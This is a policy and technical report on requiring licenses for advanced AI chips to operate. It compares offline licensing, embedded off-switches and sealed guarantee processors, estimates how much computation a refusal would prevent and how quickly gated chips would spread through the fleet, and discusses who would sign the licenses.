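### Foster's plan to require a license

In May 2025, Foster told Reuters that he wanted to track chips after their sale and to prevent them from starting up without a proper license under the export rules. He had wanted both from the beginning, but the Chip Security Act pursues the first aim. As ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* points out, timed replies reveal smuggling only after it has happened and give nobody a way to disconnect the chip.

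Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Infobae reports that it would require licenses to operate advanced processors, and that each processor would have to verify its license before connecting. ynet says a processor would need a valid license to operate at all. The difference matters because a processor that needed a license only to join a network might still compute offline.

Under the stricter version, the 2,000 chips from Johor would not start in Shenzhen without a valid license, and the authority would not need to find them or persuade a Chinese court to act. An owner who ignored the authority could no longer continue the run. Reuters noted that this would be technically harder than checking location, and Foster said it was time to ask chipmakers how they would build it.

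## Specify a chip that needs permission to run

The kind of license Foster wants would reverse the H100's threat model, because the chip would have to treat its own owner as the adversary. It would enforce a rule that it does no useful work without an outside authority's approval, whereas the H100 protects a tenant's data.

The usual design is offline licensing. The authority signs a small license file that allows one chip a limited amount of use. The chip checks the signature itself, so it needs no live connection to the authority. It stops or slows down when the allowance runs out.

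*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them require an authority's approval before a training run, but only one of the four includes offline licensing, which could make the chips enforce the approval. The other three include kill switches. If a kill switch works by receiving a command to stop, the owner can defeat it by blocking the command, whereas blocking a license would only stop the owner's own chips.

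### The owner as the adversary

Whoever writes the specification has to decide how hostile an owner to plan for. O'Gara and colleagues describe three levels of attacker. Those at the lowest level spend little and badly want to avoid discovery, those in the middle spend a lot but still want to avoid discovery, and those at the highest spend a lot and do not care who knows. An ordinary cloud company probably belongs at the lowest level, a smuggling network in the middle, and a government that has left a treaty at the highest. A seal that shows an inspector that someone has opened a chip may deter the company and the smugglers, but not the government.

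A licensed chip must also withstand the sophisticated physical attacks that Nvidia left out of the H100's threat model, because its owner can practice on spares. But the authority does not need every chip to be unbreakable. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, argues that it is most important to prevent attacks an owner can repeat cheaply on thousands of chips. If one team needed a day to unlock each chip, it would need 274 years to unlock 100,000. A firmware flaw that let the owner unlock every chip with the same download would be far worse.

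Denial of service, which Nvidia also left out of its threat model, no longer counts as an attack here, because a chip without power can't do forbidden work. The risk is now to honest owners, whose chips will stop if the authority loses its signing key or responds late.

The new threat model is easier to defend against in one respect, because a chip can check a license with only the authority's public key, which is not secret, whereas signing an attestation requires a private key that nobody can read. An owner who copied everything in the chip still could not forge a license, and would have to replace the key or disable the check on each chip.

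### Eight requirements

We can derive the requirements by asking what an owner without permission would try.

1. The chip refuses by default. The owner's easiest attack is to ignore the authority, so a chip without a license must do no useful work.
2. The chip holds the authority's public key where the owner cannot change it. An owner who could substitute another key could sign their own licenses.
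3. Each chip has an identity that the owner cannot change, and each license is for one chip. Otherwise a single license could unlock the whole data center.
4. Each license works only once. The chip either remembers which licenses it has used or generates a fresh nonce that the next license must contain.
5. The chip measures its own use with a meter that the owner cannot reset, slow down or disconnect.
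6. Each license expires, and the chip then goes back to refusing.
7. No setting, debugging mode or older version of the firmware turns the check off.
8. The gate acts on the computation itself, not on the driver or the network connection, which an owner could replace or do without.

Making a license work only once is difficult. If the chip records used licenses in ordinary flash memory, the owner can save a copy of that memory, use a license, and then restore the copy to use the license again. Signing the record does not prevent this, because the old record also has a valid signature.

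Fuses are safer because the chip can burn them but cannot restore them. Petrie suggests using spare fuses to count licenses, but guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license burned one bit, 100 bits would last less than two years at one license a week. Longer licenses would use up the fuses more slowly, but the authority would then wait longer for a refusal to take effect.

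A fresh nonce lets the chip reject old licenses without having to remember them. The chip generates a random number when it starts, the owner sends the number to the authority, and the chip accepts only a signed license that contains it. This reverses attestation, in which the outside party picks the nonce and the chip signs it. The drawback is that the chip needs a reply from the authority every time it restarts.

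The meter also needs protection from physical interference, such as cutting the wire that carries its signal. Petrie proposes comparing several meters and canceling the remaining allowance if they disagree. Without this penalty, an owner could keep tampering until it worked. The chip must also check its meter against the allowance often, ideally as part of an operation that every program must use.

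A license can expire when its allowance runs out or on a set date. Petrie's license has an allowance but no date, so an owner can save unused licenses for a time when the authority has stopped issuing them. He proposes that, before signing new licenses, the authority require an attestation that the chip has used its old ones. A date would limit hoarding directly, but the chip would need a clock that the owner cannot set back, even while the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues list a real-time clock and a secure power source among the components such mechanisms might need.

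### One license, from request to expiry

Suppose a laboratory owns 100,000 chips that meet these requirements. Under Petrie's design, one of them would go through the following cycle:

1. The chip starts up and checks its firmware's signature. It finds no unused license in its memory, so it sends the host an error message and does no computing.
2. The laboratory sends the authority the identity numbers of its chips. The authority may also ask who owns them, where they are and what they are for. Email or a web portal is enough, so the chips can stay on a network with no outside connection.
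3. The authority approves the request. It signs a license with the chip's identity number, an allowance of 10^15 clock cycles, and the license number 7.
4. The laboratory loads the license. The chip confirms that the identity number is its own, that it has never used a license numbered 7 or higher, that the allowance is a sensible amount, and that the signature matches the authority's public key.
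5. The chip permanently records the number 7. Only then does it add the allowance to its meter.
6. The chip works normally while the meter counts down. At 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100, the allowance lasts 6.8 days.
7. The meter reaches zero, and the chip looks for a license with a higher number. If the authority has refused to sign one, the chip halts.

The order in step 5 matters because, if the chip added the allowance first, an owner who found a way to block the recording could reuse license 7 indefinitely.

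A chip that loses power also loses the rest of its allowance, because saving the meter reading would require memory that the chip can rewrite but its owner can't. A chip that restarts on Tuesday may therefore need a new license six days early. One missing license can hold up many chips, since GPUs in a training run have to combine their results at every step. If one license in a thousand failed, 100 of the laboratory's chips would drop out. The laboratory would reasonably ask for a spare license for each chip, but a dishonest laboratory could use the spares to continue the run after a refusal.

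Petrie took the idea of offline licensing from two earlier papers. One is *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, which Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organization. According to Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper appeared in January 2024 and addressed export-control goals. The paper's subtitle refers to exempting chips from two export-control categories, so licensing could be a condition of exporting chips that those controls would otherwise cover.

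RAND's design, like Petrie's, consists mainly of a license, a meter, and an action that limits the chip when the license runs out. Ansari reports that a GPU with an expired license falls to 1% of its computing performance in RAND's scheme, whereas Petrie's chip stops completely. O'Gara and colleagues add that a chip could instead limit only one capability, such as memory transfers.

If an expired chip slows down instead of stopping, an honest owner whose renewal is late can still run small jobs and diagnostic tests. But slowing down doesn't fully meet the requirement to refuse by default, because one percent of a large fleet's computing power is still a lot. An owner with 10 million expired chips would have the equivalent of 100,000 working ones, as many as a frontier laboratory typically uses today.

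RAND compared its scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licenses to unlock features of their Intel processors. Intel's system shows that a chipmaker can sell hardware with features that depend on a license. It is weaker evidence about security, because a government that might gain a military advantage by breaking the lock on an AI chip has more reason to try than an Intel customer who would only save the price of a feature.

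### What Hopper and Blackwell already have

Hopper and Blackwell have some parts of this design, but Nvidia or the chip's owner controls those parts. The table lists protection against changing the firmware separately from protection against reverting to an old version, because the evidence for the two differs.

| Requirement | Hopper (H100) | Blackwell (B200) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity the owner cannot change | Present | Present |
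| Firmware the owner cannot alter | Present, controlled by Nvidia | Probably the same |
| No return to old firmware | Present on at least one model, controlled by Nvidia | Unconfirmed |
| Refusal by default | Absent; the ready state is similar, but the user controls it | Absent, as far as anyone has shown |
| Outside authority's public key | Absent; the firmware check relies on Nvidia's signature | No sign of one |
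| Licenses that work only once | Absent | No sign of them |
| Meter the owner cannot reset | Absent; the chip has counters, but not tamper-resistant ones | No sign of one |
| Expiry | Absent | No sign of it |
| No mode that turns protection off | Absent; the host controls confidential mode | Absent; the host controls confidential mode |
| Gate on the computation itself | Absent; the signature check covers only firmware | Absent, as far as anyone has shown |

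The evidence for the H100 is good. Gu and colleagues confirm the identity key, the firmware signatures and the user's control of the ready state. Petrie supports the protection against old firmware by quoting Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, one version of the chip, which lists "code authentication, rollback protection and key revocation". He infers that the chip must have secure memory that stores the lowest permitted firmware version number, but cannot tell whether it also has room to record licenses.

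The meter row is the most misleading because the H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, traffic between chips, and power, according to Ansari. But Nvidia built these counters for debugging, and software can reach them through the firmware, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a meter that must withstand a hostile owner. The H100 also disables its performance counters in full confidential mode. A licensed chip would need a separate meter that keeps counting in every mode.

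Petrie concludes that the H100 appears to have all the hardware features his design most needs. He means that Nvidia could build a license check from existing parts. The table lists many absences because it shows whether the chip has such a check now.

There is less evidence for Blackwell. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence attests individual Blackwell GPUs, so each must have its own identity. The driver code that Gu and colleagues examined suggests Blackwell starts one of its security processors much as Hopper does, so it probably checks firmware signatures too. Asad and Grunseid toggled confidential mode themselves for their benchmark, and they mention no license.

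Nvidia's denial that its GPUs contain kill switches is also hard to reconcile with a chip that stops without a license. Neither the denial nor the benchmark rules out a dormant circuit in Blackwell. But an authority gains nothing from a circuit it cannot use, so a buyer should treat the features in the unconfirmed rows as absent until Nvidia documents them.

### How much computation a refusal prevents

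A refusal takes effect only when the current license runs out, so the length of a license determines how much computation the owner can still do. Let *N* be the number of chips, *r* the useful operations each performs per second, and *T* the length of a license in seconds. The computation that one round of licenses permits is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *T*.

At 40% of its maximum speed with 16-bit numbers, a plausible rate for a well-run training job, an H100 does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. At that rate, one chip does about 2.4 × 10^20 operations in a week (604,800 seconds), and 100,000 chips do about 2.4 × 10^25.

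Suppose the laboratory wants to train a model with 10^26 operations. A 2023 executive order, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models above this size to the American government. Four weekly licenses would cover 97% of the run, and the laboratory would need a fifth for the last day or so. If the authority refuses the third license, the run stops at 4.8 × 10^25 operations, just under halfway.

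Under RAND's 1% limit, the expired chips would continue at 2.4 × 10^23 operations a week, and the laboratory would need about four more years to finish. For a run of this size, slowing the chips down is nearly as good as stopping them. But the same chips could finish a job of 10^23 operations in three days, which is a serious weakness if the authority is worried about small modifications to a dangerous model.

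A weekly license gives the authority weekly control only if it can keep the laboratory from saving up licenses. If the laboratory has saved one for each chip, refusing the third license stops the run at 7.3 × 10^25 instead of 4.8 × 10^25. If it has saved two for each chip, the run gets 97% of the way to completion.

The right license length also depends on the size of the run that the authority wants to stop. A 30-day license for 100,000 H100s permits slightly more than 10^26 operations, so the laboratory could finish a run of that size before the authority could refuse to renew the license. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that some regulatory proposals set a first ceiling at only 10^25 operations. The same chips would pass that in three days, so a weekly license would be too long, but a daily one would work. As better algorithms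 reduce the computation a dangerous model needs, the authority would have to lower its ceiling and shorten its licenses.

Larger fleets also need shorter licenses. A million H100s would complete the 10^26 run in three days. Epoch thought the largest company might have 100 million by 2030, which would complete it in 42 minutes. No authority could review requests that often, so it would have to leave most of the chips unlicensed or decide what they may do before they start.

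A refusal also leaves the laboratory with a model already trained for 4.8 × 10^25 operations, which it could try to finish training elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Unless someone retrofits those chips with a license check, a laboratory that obtains enough of them can continue training.

### License time, quantity or a named workload

An authority can license a chip for a period of time, for a quantity of computation, or for a particular job.

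| License | What the chip must measure | What the authority can limit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Clock cycles or the date | How long the chip works |
| Quantity | Operations, memory transfers or energy | How much work the chip does |
| Named workload | The program, weights and data, as well as the amount of use | Which job the chip does |

Petrie's license is a time license, because it counts clock cycles, which closely track how long a chip has been on. He chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and because he aimed only to turn chips on or off. But each cycle uses up the same amount of the license, however much work the chip does in it. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If the laboratory switched to 8-bit numbers and kept the chips equally busy, its first two weekly licenses would cover 9.7 × 10^25 operations,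 and the run would be almost finished by the time the authority refused the third.

Counting operations would prevent this, but the authority has to decide which operations count. O'Gara and colleagues list separate meters for floating-point arithmetic, integer arithmetic, memory transfers, traffic between chips, and energy. Several meters together would be harder to evade than one. If the chip counted only floating-point operations, for example, the owner could try to train with integer arithmetic. *Resourced Authority* (2026) adds that the license must state its budget in a unit the hardware can meter, such as operations, tokens or running time.

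Under a quantity license, a company that never receives more than 5 × 10^25 operations in total, and has no other chips, cannot complete a run of 10^26, whatever it tells the authority. But companies also use their chips to serve customers, which can keep 100,000 chips as busy as training does, at 2.4 × 10^25 operations a week. A budget large enough for five weeks of ordinary business is therefore also large enough for the forbidden run.

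Neither time nor quantity licenses can be used to distinguish harmful programs from harmless ones. To determine whether it may continue running, the chip checks only its identity number, the license number, the signature and the meter reading. If a program that answers customers' questions and one that trains a cyberweapon use the same number of cycles or operations, the check gives the same result for both, however accurate the meter is.

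Small jobs are also a problem for quantity licenses. Ansari describes four ways to get a more capable model without a single large training run. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, train a new one on the outputs of a stronger one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or let a finished model use more computation for each answer. An authority that looks only for large totals could miss all four.

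The chip could perhaps classify its workload from its own activity. Ansari mentions a proposal to use the proportion of multiply-and-add operations, which are unusually common in AI work. This might distinguish AI from a climate simulation, but permitted and forbidden AI training both consist largely of these operations.

A license for a named workload is meant to solve this problem. In *Resourced Authority*, this license contains a model's identity, a budget, a start and end time, and a policy. A license for training would also need hashes of the training program, starting weights, data and settings. The chip would compare these with hashes of what the owner had loaded, and would not run if any differed.

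The comparison is limited by what the chip measures, and the H100 measures its firmware, not the tenant's program. Hashing the code sent to the GPU would not be enough, because a forbidden run could use the same code as a permitted one. That code consists of many small pieces, most of which do general tasks such as multiplying two matrices. The program that decides which matrices to multiply runs on the CPU.

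The gate therefore has to cover the central processor as well. In a confidential session today, the virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation before trusting it with data. A workload license needs the reverse check. The GPU, or some part of the system that the owner cannot bypass, must verify the virtual machine's measurements and accept work only from that virtual machine. As with attestation, the measured software must not run arbitrary scripts, and the authority must trust the maker of the central processor too.

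A chip can check the weights of a finished model more easily than those of a model in training. When a company serves a model, the weights stay the same, so the chip can compare their hash with the one in the license. In training, the weights change at every step, so the hash of the starting weights no longer matches after the first step.

Ansari describes research that could help inspectors check training. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector can then repeat a few of these stretches and see whether the results agree. The authority could require a record of the first week's training before issuing the laboratory's second weekly license, which would contain the hash of the weights at the end of that first week. A laboratory that had secretly trained a different model would have to fake a record that passed the spot checks. Ansari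 says these methods still need research and development, and they would catch a cheat only at the next renewal unless the chip also checked the program as it ran.

Even perfect measurements would not show whether a job was safe. *Resourced Authority* separates the evidence that hardware can supply, such as which model ran and for how long, from the judgment of whether it did harm. For example, a company could get a license to serve an approved model, then use the answers to train another model on unlicensed chips. The licensed chips would correctly report that the approved model had run, so someone would have to look at what the company did with the answers to notice the problem.

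Probably only the largest fleets justify the extra trouble of workload licenses. A university with 200 H100s would need about 40 years to perform 10^26 operations, so a time license is enough to keep it from doing so alone. The authority would still need to know who owned the chips, because 500 such universities working together would have as many as the laboratory. For the handful of companies with 100,000 chips or more, a time license would force the authority to either stop the whole business or let everything run, so being able to approve one job and refuse another would be very useful.

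## Choose where to build the gate

A license check can restrain an owner only if the owner cannot remove it. James Petrie, alone or with others, has proposed three places to put the check: in the firmware of existing chips, in thousands of small circuits spread across a new chip, or in a second processor that shares a sealed box with the chip. He presents the firmware version as a quick first step and the other two as stronger protection that would take longer.

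### Plan for an owner with spare chips

A thief who gets into a data center might have a few hours with one machine, but the owner has years and spare chips to practice on, and can buy the laboratory equipment that chipmakers use to find faults in their own products. O'Gara and colleagues note that some of this equipment, such as electron microscopes, is getting cheaper.

No gate is likely to hold against every owner forever, so a designer has to ask how much it would cost to break. If it costs *F* to find a way past the gate and *c* to apply it to each chip, unlocking *n* chips costs

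*F*/*n* + *c*

per chip. Suppose a secret project spends $1 billion finding a method. Over 10,000 chips, the research costs $100,000 per chip, but over a million chips it costs only $1,000. The more chips the owner has, the more the total depends on *c*. For a flaw in software, *c* is close to zero because one download unlocks every chip. If each chip needs delicate work in a laboratory, *c* stays high however many chips the owner has.

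Designers can also limit how many chips a single successful attack works on. O'Gara and colleagues suggest varying the design, so that a method that works on some chips fails on others. They also expect owners to replace their chips every two or three years. If each new generation fixes the known flaws, attackers have to start again.

They describe hardware that makes an attack more expensive, tamper-evident hardware (such as a seal), and tamper-respondent hardware, which reacts to an attack by, for example, deleting its keys.

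A seal can be useful even if the inspector checks only a few chips. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips, and the inspector picks 300 at random. The chance that all 300 are untouched is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the seals reveal only half of the alterations, the chance falls to about 78%. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) warns that the owner could report altered chips as lost, and that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated.

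A chip can keep computing after its seal is broken, so an authority facing a government that has openly left a treaty needs hardware that stops working when someone attacks it.

### Update the firmware on existing chips

Petrie's 2024 design puts the license check in the chip's firmware. It needs three hardware features, which he considers relatively common: firmware verification, protection against rollback to older versions, and secure memory that keeps its contents when the power is off.

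The firmware file would include the authority's public key, and the chipmaker's signature on the file would keep the owner from replacing the key. The check would need no extra chip area, and Petrie doesn't estimate what it would cost.

He estimates three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version and a year for delivery to new and existing chips. He compares the job with the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, and expects a license check to be simpler because it does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. But the chips' design details are not public, and his paper reports no working version. An outside researcher cannot easily build one for an H100, since the chip only runs firmware that Nvidia has signed.

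The design's main weakness is that it relies on a single check. Petrie acknowledges that physical attacks could defeat it, though he thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. Petrie and Aarne add that physical interference can make some chips accept unsigned firmware. Petrie has no general solution for an owner who tampers with the meter. The mechanism that halts the chip needs protection too, and he leaves that to whoever builds it.

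A software flaw would be worse. Suppose the chipmaker signs firmware with a flaw that lets owners skip the license check. It can release a corrected version, but an owner who benefits from the flaw has no reason to install it. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each license could specify the oldest firmware version it will work with. This would force owners to accept new rules, but it would not help against a flaw that lets the chip run without a license.

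The firmware gate would probably hold against a company that fears prosecution, or a smuggler without a hardware laboratory. It would be a weak basis for an agreement between rival governments. Petrie recommends independent testing, because chipmakers have an incentive to keep costs down and avoid disrupting their customers. He also wants later, more secure hardware to use the same licenses, so that an authority could start issuing them early and keep its procedures when better chips arrive.

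### Spread the check across a new chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block checks its own license and controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data to the right part of the chip. If enough blocks stop, the chip's results are useless.

Each block has an allowance that starts at zero when the chip is turned on, rises when the block receives a valid license, and falls by one with each operation. The block stops working when its allowance reaches zero. Each block also generates its own random 128-bit nonce, which its next license must match.

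Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licenses, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 10^−25. The authority's public key is permanently wired into the circuit, so the owner cannot change it with a software update. The main design also stores no secret for the owner to steal.

The blocks are small. Other researchers have designed signature-checking circuits with about 9,000 logic gates, or just under 40,000 transistors. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks 40,000 per block is tight once designers add detectors for physical interference and protection against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's power use. Protection against power-use attacks matters less in a block that stores no secrets. Even if each block were three times as large, 10,000 of them would use only 1.5% of the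 chip's transistors.

Communication may be a bigger problem than chip area. Petrie estimates that the nonces require about 10 kilobytes of output, and acknowledges that this may worry operators who keep their machines off the internet to prevent theft. But a 128-bit nonce is 16 bytes, so 10 kilobytes would be enough for only about 600 blocks, and a chip with 10,000 blocks would output 160 kilobytes. A laboratory with 100,000 such chips would have to send out 16 gigabytes of random-looking numbers for each round of licenses, and an employee could hide encrypted stolen data among them.

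Petrie's main aim is to stop a secret $1 billion project from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. He also considers a government that attacks its chips openly. Either would have to alter thousands of separate circuits on each chip without damaging the parts that do the computing, which would keep *c* high. He says in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block, and in another that defeating most would be enough. He reports no test of how many idle blocks a chip could tolerate.

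Thousands of copies of one block would share the same design flaws, so Petrie suggests mixing several designs in each chip. Some blocks could use a permanent counter instead of random numbers, and others could use a different kind of cryptography. A few could use no cryptography and check each license against a long secret that the authority also holds. Auditors would have to confirm that no useful route through the chip avoids all the blocks.

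This gate has to be built into new chips and cannot be added to existing ones. In his earlier paper, Petrie expected a hardware version of licensing to take two to four years. His off-switch paper relies on published circuit sizes and reports no prototype, so the 0.5% figure shows that the blocks would fit, but not that a chip containing them would work reliably or resist attack.

### Seal a second processor in with the chip

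A chip with hardwired blocks would be hard to adapt if the authority later wanted to check something new. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more adaptable design called flexHEG. Its two main parts are a guarantee processor that monitors what the AI chip does and a secure enclosure around both the processor and the chip.

The guarantee processor can sign statements about the chip's work without revealing other details, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. It can also enforce rules, such as one that blocks the chip unless the owner has installed an approved update in the past three months. Because it runs ordinary software, an authority could start with simple time licenses and later add checks on particular workloads.

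When sensors in the enclosure detect an attempt to open it, the system wipes its secret keys and can also disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne explain that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for checking what an owner has done. A promise about future use requires permanent disabling, because otherwise the owner could wait until the promise became inconvenient and then openly break the gate. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

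The guarantee processor is most useful if everything entering or leaving the AI chip has to pass through it or a buffer it can read. Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. They consider the network card the most promising place for an interlock that other companies could add to existing machines. This card connects a server to the rest of the data center. Amazon already uses its own network cards for a similar purpose, to keep customers' virtual machines separate from each other.

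However, one rack can hold 72 Blackwell GPUs that exchange data over NVLink, without using these network cards. A gate in the network card could stop an owner from linking thousands of chips for a large run, but a single rack might still do useful work without permission. A gate inside the chip would avoid this problem, but it would have to handle far more data. An H100 moves about 3 terabytes per second to and from its memory, compared with 0.9 over NVLink and 0.13 over PCIe.

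Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, energy or board space, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%. These order-of-magnitude estimates count the extra work but not delays. The slowdown could be larger, given the loss of bandwidth that Asad and Grunseid measured on Blackwell. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest keeping the total increase in cost to 1–2% ordinarily, or 5% if a regulation requires the gate.

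Heat and repairs make the enclosure harder to build. A B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so cooling air or liquid has to pass through the walls without giving an attacker a way in. AI hardware also fails often. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. If technicians cannot open the enclosure, one faulty part may make everything inside unusable. Designers could put a whole rack in one enclosure with some spare chips, but an attacker who got in would reach every chip in the rack.

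False alarms could be expensive too. If one enclosure in 100,000 gave a false alarm each day and destroyed its chip, a laboratory with 100,000 separately enclosed chips would lose about one a day.

Secure enclosures already protect small devices that store cryptographic keys. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025, IBM and a company called Private Machines sold four devices with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government security standard. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. But Petrie and Aarne think a government could probably defeat the best current enclosures. They cannot estimate what the attack would cost per device, so *c*, the number that matters most for a large fleet, is unknown.

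A rival government that had helped design the enclosures might not need to open them, because it could plant a subtle weakness and use it later. Ansari considers such sabotage a more serious threat from governments than attacks on individual chips, since one hidden flaw can affect a whole production run. Petrie and colleagues propose publishing the design and letting experts compare it with randomly chosen chips. Such comparisons become harder as chips become denser and more complex.

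One prototype measures a chip's power use in detail. This could help a guarantee processor judge what the chip is doing, but the prototype is a long way from a sealed processor that can stop a training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe flexHEG modules as "conceptual" and recommend working on simpler offline licensing at the same time.

Petrie and Aarne propose a research program costing $10 million to $100 million, and think a tamper-evident enclosure could be ready in one to three years. The full system could follow in two to four years if it is easy to add to existing machines. If not, the authority would have to wait for chipmakers to build it into new ones.

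### Compare how ready the designs are

Ansari's April 2026 survey rates each mechanism by the most advanced version on public record and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means it is technically plausible but has no working prototype.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Inspections of data centers | Currently deployable |
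| License checks that build on existing commercial security hardware | Near-term |
| License checks that can resist a government with physical access | Requires R&D |
| Meters on the chip that count operations | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches built into the chip | Requires R&D |
| Claims verified by a flexHEG processor | Requires R&D |
| Remote disabling of chips | Requires R&D; speculative politically |
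| Limits built into chips on how fast they can exchange data | Speculative |

The second row is the closest to Petrie's firmware design. Ansari's rating supports Petrie's view that existing chips have useful parts, but it doesn't confirm that anyone could deliver the gate in a year. The off-switches and flexHEG get the same rating, although their problems differ. The off-switches are simple, well-understood circuits that have to be built into a very complicated chip. FlexHEG can start outside the chip, but it needs a better enclosure than anyone has publicly demonstrated for AI hardware.

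For domestic regulation, Ansari suggests adapting chips' existing counters, if cloud companies cooperate. For international agreements, he prefers a guarantee processor in an enclosure. He argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as an attack costs companies and smugglers more than obeying the rules and leaves evidence when a government tries it. He compares this to the inspection of nuclear materials.

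That standard is reasonable if the evidence arrives in time for others to respond. It is too low for an authority that needs to stop a government from finishing one decisive training run, because a government that no longer cares about discovery can break the seals. A better choice would be off-switches inside an enclosure that disables the chip when it detects tampering. An attacker would have to get through the enclosure undetected and then defeat thousands of blocks. But this combination needs a new chip and a new enclosure, so it would probably take the longest.

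### Cover the chips already in use

Even if new chips have a gate, owners can keep using old chips without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts a substantial transition period in which much of the world's computing power stays outside any hardware controls.

Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from Epoch AI that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips grows by a factor of 2.3 each year. Suppose that this continues, that every new chip from today has a gate, and that nobody retires an old one. After *t* years, the share of computing power without a gate is

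1 / 2.3^*t*.

Retirement makes the share fall faster. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip lasts about three years. If every chip retires on its third birthday and past growth was equally fast, the share without a gate for the first three years is

(1 − 2.3^(*t*−3)) / (2.3^*t* − 2.3^(*t*−3)).

The top of the fraction is the old computing power still in use, and the bottom is all the computing power in use.

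| Years after the gate becomes standard | Share with a gate, if no chips retire | Share with a gate, if chips retire after three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 57% | 62% |
| 2 | 81% | 88% |
| 3 | 92% | 100% |
| 4 | 96% | 100% |

The true figures would probably lie between the two columns, because some owners will keep or resell chips that a frontier lab no longer wants. The figures also depend on rapid growth. If computing power grew by only 50% a year and nobody retired a chip, the gate would cover 70% of it after three years.

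Many chips can also lack a gate even when coverage is high. If today's fleet is the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, and none are retired, all of them would still lack a gate when coverage reaches 92%, enough for about 200 fleets of 100,000 chips.

Petrie and Aarne use Epoch's data to estimate that a generation of chips stops being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. They add one to four years for chipmakers to build a gate into all the leading designs, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. But a chip too old to train the best new model can still run an existing one, so this estimate is too optimistic for an authority that also wants to control how people use finished models.

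As long as computing power grows by a factor of 2.3 each year, waiting three years for a better gate means starting with about 12 times as much ungated computing power. Avoiding that delay is the best argument for the firmware version, even though that version is the weakest of the three. It could reach chips that companies have already bought, and rollback protection would then make it hard for them to remove.

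The owner still has to install the update. Petrie suggests governments could require this by law, or make it a condition of easier approval for future chip purchases. Chipmakers could also make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives would work on an ordinary cloud company but have little effect on a smuggler or a hostile government. If the owners of 90% of today's 20.2 million chips accepted the update, the owners who refused would still have 2 million, enough for 20 fleets of 100,000.

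## Decide who holds the authorization

Whoever signs the licenses for a gated chip gains much of the power that the chip's owner loses. A signer who can stop a dangerous training run can also stop a competitor's harmless one, and a signer who licenses its own runs has no outside check on them. Petrie leaves the choice of signer out of his off-switch design, and O'Gara and colleagues call it mainly a policy question. But engineers need at least part of the answer before they build the chip, because it has to store the signers' keys and count their signatures.

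### The vendor

An H100 runs whatever firmware Nvidia has signed. If the license check were in the firmware, Nvidia could release a version that skipped it or accepted licenses from someone new. A government with authority over Nvidia could order it to do so. Petrie and Aarne point out that consumer devices typically accept an update if the manufacturer has signed it. A committee that signed licenses for a chip like this would have control only as long as the vendor allowed it.

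Embedded off-switches reduce the problem, because the authority's public key is part of the circuit and no update can replace it. But the vendor could still put a weakness in the circuit. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest ways to monitor production of the sealed flexHEG devices. Inspectors could lock the factory's equipment to an agreed design, and someone other than the manufacturer could test every guarantee processor. Inspectors would also examine one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

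### A single government

Under Foster's licensing plan, the United States government would presumably issue the licenses, and it could use them to deny its rivals computing power.

Governments already use access to chips as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports* describes how America and China used access to GPUs and critical minerals against each other in their 2025 trade dispute. In March 2026, two senators urged the Commerce Department to pause or reconsider export licenses for advanced Nvidia chips going to China, and to intermediaries in Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Singapore. Suspending an export license stops only new shipments. If the chips also needed a weekly license to run, the government could shut down chips already in those countries within about a week, including those owned by companies that had not smuggled any.

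A government could also favor its own companies. In October 2025 the Senate passed a measure that would have made chipmakers fill American orders before foreign ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Senate passes bill that forces AI chipmakers to prioritize sales*. Eastland reports that lobbying led by Nvidia and backed by the White House got the measure removed from the final defense bill. Operating licenses would let a government apply the same preference to chips that foreign customers had already bought.

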